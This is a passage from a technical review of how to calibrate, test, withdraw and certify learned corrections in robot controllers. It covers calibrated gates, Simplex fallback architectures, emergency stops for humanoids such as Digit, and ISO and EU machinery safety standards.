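so it moves in the opposite direction to the command, like the reversed motor in the gating example. During calibration, the controller always commands $u = -0.3$. This makes $x$ rise, so every run is safe. The 90% margin from two-second runs is about 1.34, and with this margin the filter requires

$$u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x.$$

The filter now sends a positive command, which should raise $x$ according to its model but actually lowers it. Every run becomes unsafe in less than a second. A larger margin would make this worse, because the filter would send an even larger command in the wrong direction.

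Their remedy is to recalibrate in rounds and add an allowance for the change between rounds. Let $r_j$ be the current margin, $q_j$ the threshold measured while using it, and $\kappa$ the most that the model error can grow per unit of change in the margin. The next margin must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

With $r_j = 1.0$, $q_j = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, the smallest valid margin is 1.25, of which 0.05 allows for the change in margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the next round then keeps the chosen probability of safety, with high confidence over the calibration data. If $\kappa$ is below one third, the margin also settles to within sampling error of a fixed value.

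$\kappa$ is hard to find. The formula for it requires limits on how sharply the real system's motion can change with its state and command, and its value grows exponentially with the length of the run. A foot strike changes a robot's speed almost instantly, so the method would be hard to use for walking. But any calibrated gate or filter around a learned correction should be calibrated on data from the robot running with the correction and its limits switched on, and changing any of these requires new data.

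### BOKBO: a 5% target under four shifts

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, May 2026) tested a calibrated gate under several changes in conditions. A large frozen network proposes several actions for a simulated arm, and the software picks the best. A smaller network estimates the risk that this action will cause excessive contact force, and the gate refuses the action if the estimated risk exceeds a calibrated threshold. Without the gate, 8.6% of actions were violations, above the 5% target.

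The researchers repeatedly divided their data at random into parts for training, calibration and testing. The table gives the median violation rate among executed actions, the share of these random splits that met the target, and the median share of actions that the gate allowed:

| Condition | Violations | Splits that met the target | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
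| Higher temperature, a setting that adjusts difficulty | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| New objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| New set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More random noise in the actions | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

The median violation rate stayed below 5% under three of the four shifts. Singh and colleagues write that the gate survived four, apparently counting the test without a shift. Even under those three shifts, about one split in five missed the target, so a single calibration could easily produce a gate that lets through too many violations.

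Under the extra noise, the violation rate more than tripled, but the gate allowed a larger share of actions than before, so an operator watching only the gate would have had no warning. The limit was also close to the calibrated range. The median was 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20, the highest used in calibration, and 5.4% at 0.21.

In another test, the researchers left three of ten tasks out of training. The median violation rates on those tasks were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. The researchers count the first two as successes, although both exceed the target.

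Their calibration rule also guarantees less than they claim. It limits violations as a share of all decisions, including those to refuse an action. If the gate allows 78% of actions, a 5% limit on all decisions permits violations in up to 6.4% of the actions that the arm carries out.

The study also shows that disagreement between alternative actions can be a poor gate signal. The researchers created the alternatives by adding random noise to one proposal. Disagreement then had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise, but practically none with violations. It became somewhat informative when the variety came from the network's own random choices. Before using disagreement in a gate, a designer should check that it rises when the robot is in danger.

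### A test protocol

A test under changed conditions should separate what the baseline can do from what the limits and the trained network contribute. That takes four sets of runs, using the same starting positions, loads and pushes for each controller:

1. Run the baseline alone.
2. Replace the trained network with the most harmful correction that the limits allow, keeping the baseline, gate and filter on. The hostile-policy test by Kim and colleagues is a starting point, but the tester should also try pushes along the joint's motion.
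3. Run the baseline with the trained correction.
4. Repeat all three beyond the expected range until the robot fails or reaches a limit set for the test.

The first three sets have different meanings when they disagree:

| Baseline alone | Worst correction | Trained correction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The limits contained the worst correction tested |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | Safety depends on the network behaving as trained |
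| Passes | Fails | Fails | The trained correction does harm that the limits allow |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The robot depends on the correction |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The condition is outside the operating region |

Testers should change one condition at a time before combining changes. Load tests should include an empty gripper and small increments, because the two-joint arm's error fell from 3.6 radians at 0.2 kg to 0.19 radians at 0.4 kg. Sensor tests should add offsets, noise and delay, and contact tests should include a stiff plate with a force sensor. Testers should do the worst-correction runs in simulation first. On hardware, they can start with a small fraction of the permitted correction and attach a humanoid to a slack safety line.

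For each run, the tester should record whether the robot fell, its peak contact force, its largest tracking error and how often the bound, gate and filter acted. The tester should separately count runs in which the robot never recovers, instead of entering the maximum time for them.

Singh and colleagues found that a force limit of 50 N would have flagged 92% of expert demonstrations of one task, so they set limits for each task, the highest at 260 N. Those limits reflect the forces that a task normally involves, not what a person can withstand, so the record should contain the peak force as well as any violation.

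For each condition, the tester should count both the runs that the correction rescued from failure and those it caused to fail, because a success rate alone shows only the difference between the two counts. In the car tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding the calibrated margin made 110 episodes safe and one unsafe.

If a robot completes ten runs without a fall, its true fall rate could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a fall in the same condition. Few laboratories can do that on hardware for every load and floor, so simulation has to be used to find the worst conditions, and the hardware runs should concentrate on those.

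## Withdrawing the correction, stopping the robot and meeting safety standards

Tests can show where a learned correction does harm, but during operation the software has to detect the harm and remove the correction within a fraction of a second. Setting the correction to zero helps only if the baseline controller can recover from the robot's current state, and a sudden change of command can itself disturb the robot.

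The software can easily detect a network output that is missing, late or not a number, and reject it in the same control step. A correction that stays at its bound, a growing tracking error or a safety filter that keeps changing the command could indicate a fault or just a difficult moment in the task. Waiting for several bad readings in a row prevents false alarms but delays the response. Once withdrawn, the correction should stay off until a person or a separate check clears it for use. If it returned as soon as the error fell, it could switch on and off repeatedly, like the badly tuned gate described earlier.

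### Fading instead of cutting

To fade a correction out, the software multiplies it by a factor $s(t)$ that falls from 1 to 0:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + s(t)\,a_{\text{last}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{last}}$ is the last correction that passed the checks. Fading the network's live output instead is riskier, because a faulty network's output could jump from one limit to the other during the fade.

Consider again the lightly damped joint with a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, which a constant correction of 5 N·m holds 2.9° off target. If the software cuts the correction at once, the joint swings back through the target and about 2.1° past it. A fade reduces this swing only if it is long enough compared with the joint's natural period $P$, which is 0.63 seconds here. Ignoring damping, a linear fade of length $T$ multiplies the swing by

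$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi T/P)}{\pi T/P}\right|.$$

Fading the correction out over 0.1 seconds leaves 96% of the swing, 0.3 seconds leaves 66%, and 0.63 seconds leaves almost none. An arm on a bench can usually tolerate the longest fade. A humanoid may have lost its balance by then, so the designer needs to know how long the baseline controller still has a chance of recovering.

### The Simplex architecture

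Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to replace control programs in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described a solution called Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Simplex combines different programs that may give different outputs, as long as each meets the safety requirements. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. But copies share the same bugs, and voting makes upgrades difficult because upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, while a bug in an upgraded majority brings down the system.

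Sha and colleagues divided a machine's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. They defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to a mishap state. For a humanoid, this distance must account for speed, as the capture point does.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is slow but formally verified, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. A small verified checker checks that the fast program has only rearranged the list and that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

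Checking a robot's command is harder because there may be no known correct answer to compare it with. Simplex therefore checks the state that the command would lead to, and rejects the command if that state might lie outside the trusted controller's stability margin. Otherwise it allows the command, however odd. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the simpler one can handle.

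Phan et al. (2019) extended the architecture to neural network controllers. They call an action unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would put the system in a state where the baseline is not guaranteed to keep it safe. The decision module must switch to the baseline before such an action reaches the machine.

For a residual controller, the switch is simpler in one respect, because the baseline is already running and only the correction has to be removed. But the rule also restricts where the correction may be used. The MPC in *Residual MPC* falls on rough ground without its correction, so a Simplex system with that MPC as its trusted controller could not allow the robot to walk there. The system would need a different trusted controller, perhaps one that can lower the robot to its knees on uneven ground.

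The hard part is finding the states from which the baseline can recover. Yang, Islam and colleagues calculate this recoverable region with barrier certificates, which are proofs similar to Lyapunov proofs. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) starts with a known region and extends it while the system runs by calculating which states the system could reach. Its case studies include a self-driving car on a race track. Neither method extends easily to a humanoid whose baseline is a neural network, for which designers usually have only push tests.

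Damage can also invalidate the safe region. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure changes the dynamics, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may not work on the damaged one. A weakened knee motor could both trigger withdrawal of the learned correction and leave the baseline controller unable to balance the robot. The region can also shrink without damage, for example when someone parks a trolley where the robot would step to recover.

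### How much time is left

The check by Phan et al. covers the next time step, which is enough if the baseline takes over immediately. If detection is delayed and the correction fades out gradually, the check has to cover a longer period. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a potentially unsafe course.

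The pendulum model gives such a deadline for a standing humanoid. The foot can move the centre of pressure 10 cm forward, and a faulty correction shifts it back by $b = 2$ cm. Let $m$ be the spare margin, which is 10 cm minus the position of the capture point when the fault begins. If the correction stays at full strength, the time until the baseline can no longer recover without a step is

$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\frac{b}{b-m} \qquad (m < b),$$

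with $\omega = 3.3$ per second. If $m$ is larger than $b$, the baseline can recover even with the correction still acting.

China's first national standards for humanoids provide realistic figures for estimating the detection delay. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the standards require a robot to update its own state at least 200 times a second and calculate whole-body motion at least every 20 ms, and recommend joint control cycles of no more than 1 ms. Suppose the sensor reading is 5 ms old, the fault occurs up to 20 ms before the next calculation, the monitor takes three 20 ms cycles to confirm it, and the new command takes 1 ms to reach the joint. These delays add up to as much as 86 ms, and a 100 ms fade brings the total to as much as 186 ms.

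| Capture point when the fault begins | Spare margin | Time left | Result with 86 ms delay and 100 ms fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 87 ms | Too late |
| 9.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 210 ms | In time |
| 8.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 420 ms | In time |
| Below 8.0 cm | More than 2.0 cm | No deadline | In time |

In the first row, an immediate cut would leave a margin of 1 ms. A monitor could therefore set the fade time based on the current margin, and cut the correction immediately when the margin is too short for a fade.

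Adding the two times is slightly too cautious, because the correction weakens during the fade. With a linear fade of length $T$ after a delay $t_d$, the baseline can still recover if

$$m > b\left[1 - e^{-\omega t_d}\,\frac{1-e^{-\omega T}}{\omega T}\right].$$

With a spare margin of 1 cm, this allows a fade of up to about 0.27 seconds, while the simple sum allows only 0.12 seconds. The model still assumes perfect sensing and an ankle that responds instantly, so a designer should leave much of that difference unused. With a trigger as slow as average reward, which takes about 0.2 seconds to respond, even a 0.1-second fade comes too late for the robot in the second row.

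### Stopping an arm and stopping a humanoid

If the baseline cannot recover either, the whole robot has to stop. In machine safety, a *category 0 stop* removes motor power at once, while a *category 1 stop* brings the machine to rest under control before removing power. An industrial arm can usually do either, because its brakes close when the power goes and hold the joints in place, so the arm does not collapse. It may still trap someone's hand while it holds its position.

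A standing humanoid falls over when it loses power. This is a problem even in a category 1 stop, which cuts power at the end, so the robot first needs to reach a posture that is stable without power, such as kneeling or sitting.

Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility Robotics, works in warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that Digit once had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility therefore put a safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer, on board. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled stop if it loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling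 over.

These measures were not enough for people to work next to Digit. Agility says every Digit in the field has worked behind physical barriers whenever its motion or stability could endanger employees.

### Kneeling, sitting and falling

Agility unveiled the next version, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls the design a milestone for the industry. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility calls its goal *cooperative safety*, meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers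 or physical contact.

Kneeling is a sensible fallback because a kneeling robot has less far to fall and can switch off its motors, but getting there takes time and active balance. If the 50 kg robot from the pendulum example lowers its centre of mass from 90 to 45 cm, accelerating and then braking at 3 m/s², the move takes about 0.78 seconds. An uncorrected balance error would grow more than tenfold in that time. While the robot accelerates downwards, its feet carry only about 70% of its weight, which reduces the torque its ankles can use for balance. The kneel therefore needs power, working sensors and a balance controller. It should also have its own tests with the loads the robot carries, such as the 50 pounds (about 23 kg) that Digit 5 can lift repeatedly.

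The time a robot takes to kneel also affects how far it must stay from people. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and 0.78 seconds to kneel, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.6 m before it has finished kneeling. A robot that might fall at any moment also has to stay at least its own height from people, and further if its arms are outstretched.

When the motors lose power or the robot can no longer recover its balance, it can only try to fall less harmfully. A fall from full height gives the 50 kg robot about 440 joules of energy. If its body stops within 2 cm, the average force is about 22,000 N, but if bending arms or padding spread the stop over 10 cm, the force is about 4,400 N. Crouching first halves the energy. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2002, when Kiyoshi Fujiwara and colleagues in Japan programmed a humanoid to fall with motions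 modelled on judo breakfalls. In 2015, Sehoon Ha and Karen Liu planned falls as a series of contacts, so that no single impact had to absorb all the momentum. New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, a product description, describes a robot that can similarly use its arms to slow a fall.

This research is mainly about protecting the robot. A falling robot that puts out an arm may save its expensive head but hit a bystander, so a fall controller for use near people needs data on where they are. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that recent work on physical safety includes controllers that handle falls and hardware faults, but that research lags in adapting to the main safety standards.

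### What the rules ask for

ISO 10218-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for designing industrial robots safely, reducing the risks that remain and informing users. The current edition, published on 5 February 2025, treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the danger also depends on the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. For example, an arm that is acceptable with a soft gripper may be unacceptable with a knife.

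Part 2 of the standard covers the complete application, including contact with people. Its contact limits build on a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. For steady pressing, it allows 140 N on the hand but only 65 N on the face. It allows twice as much force on the hand in a brief impact. In the earlier example of a 5 cm shift on a stiff virtual spring, the correction alone could add 100 N, which would exceed the limit for the face. A sharp edge can reach the pressure limit at a much lower force.

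The corresponding standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft under consultation, according to ISO. It will cover industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out robots whose travel a person controls entirely. A second part will deal with installing these robots for a particular job. The UK trade association MTA asked for comments on the original proposal by 12 April 2025, and work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. Agility, which will be one of the first companies that need to meet the international standard, is helping to write it.

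A different standard for walking robots, ISO 18646-5:2026, was approved on 24 July 2026 and attracted attention that September. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reported it as the world's first international standard for assessing walking robots, with tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. It covers only performance. Its official scope states that it is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements", so a robot could do well in every test and still lack a safe way to stop.

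China's six humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, also deal largely with performance, such as walking at 1 m/s or more and picking up rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts. They do recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. That limit makes collisions milder and leaves more time to react, but does little to soften a fall.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, and that delays to parts of the EU's AI Act do not postpone it. As of September 2026, none of the five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots had been published. Manufacturers will still have to show that their robots meet the Regulation's safety requirements, but without a published standard to follow, they will have to make more of the argument themselves. The same humanoid may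 also fall under different standards depending on whether it is used on a production line or in a shop.

The Regulation requires an outside body to assess machinery in which systems with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning perform safety functions. It also requires control systems with such behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether a network that stopped learning before sale counts as self-evolving. Either way, a correction that improves accuracy on a stable arm performs no safety function. But if a humanoid would fall on people without its correction, an assessor has good reason to treat the correction as part of a safety function.

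### What an assessor can accept

A *safety-rated* component is one whose maker has shown that it rarely fails in a dangerous way. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit has a communication protocol designed for safety and safety functions that meet *performance level d*, which means that a dangerous failure occurs less than once in a million hours on average. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours, or 340 years, without such a failure. Makers therefore rely on simple designs, duplicated parts, self-checks and known failure rates of components.

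Nobody can currently make that kind of argument for a typical learned correction. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) illustrates the gap with a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time, which still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. The assessor does not need to know how reliable the network is if a rated component limits what it can do. The safety case then assumes that the network always outputs the worst correction within the bound, and shows that the baseline can handle it. The ISS proofs and the worst-correction runs of the test protocol use the same reasoning. It also lets engineers retrain the network without reopening that part of the case, as long as the bound and the baseline stay the same.

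What the assessor has to assume depends on where the bound is:

| Place of the bound | Worst case after a software fault |
|---|---|
| A tanh function in the network | Any correction the motors can carry out |
| Clipping in the ordinary control program | Any correction, possibly with the baseline failing too |
| A rated controller that adds the correction to the baseline | The worst correction within the bound |
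| A rated torque or speed limit in the motor drive | The worst total command within the drive's limit |

A bound in ordinary software can fail even after working perfectly for years. A memory error can change the limit, an update can confuse degrees with radians, or the program can freeze while the motors carry out its last command. The assessor therefore has to assume the motor can apply its full torque, which for the G1's knee is up to 111 N·m, even if the software is supposed to limit the correction to 5 N·m.

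Sha lists three conditions for a trusted component that runs alongside an untrusted one. Faults in the untrusted component must not corrupt the trusted one, the trusted one must always run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault the designers have planned for. If a neural network and its baseline controller share a processor, a slow network calculation can delay the baseline and violate the second condition. Sha's group proposed putting the trusted component in programmable hardware, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. Canadian nuclear rules go further and require complete separation between a power plant's safety and control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

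A designer could run an arm's baseline impedance controller on a safety-rated computer and let a second computer send it corrections. The safety-rated computer would clip each correction, limit its rate of change, add it to the baseline's command and fade it out if a message arrived late. The baseline's sensors, the communication link and the means of cutting motor power would also have to be safety-rated.

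This arrangement is much harder to apply to a humanoid, whose baseline controller usually lacks a stability proof and often needs a fast general-purpose computer. A safety-rated bound would still limit the correction, but an assessor could not conclude from it that the robot will stay upright. For now, it is a stronger safety argument to assume that the robot may fall and to keep people out of its reach, either with barriers or with a safety-rated system that detects them early enough.

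When a robot works without barriers, detecting people brings machine learning back into the safety function. Digit 5 uses an NVIDIA computer for this detection. NVIDIA says that several certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise its inspection laboratory as part of their certification process, but this recognition does not certify any particular robot. Agility argues that developers should measure how often and why such a detector fails, and keep monitoring it in use for new conditions and declining accuracy. An assessor would also need the detector's miss rate for people who are crouching, partly hidden or carrying boxes, because a safety computer cannot stop the robot for someone the detector has missed.
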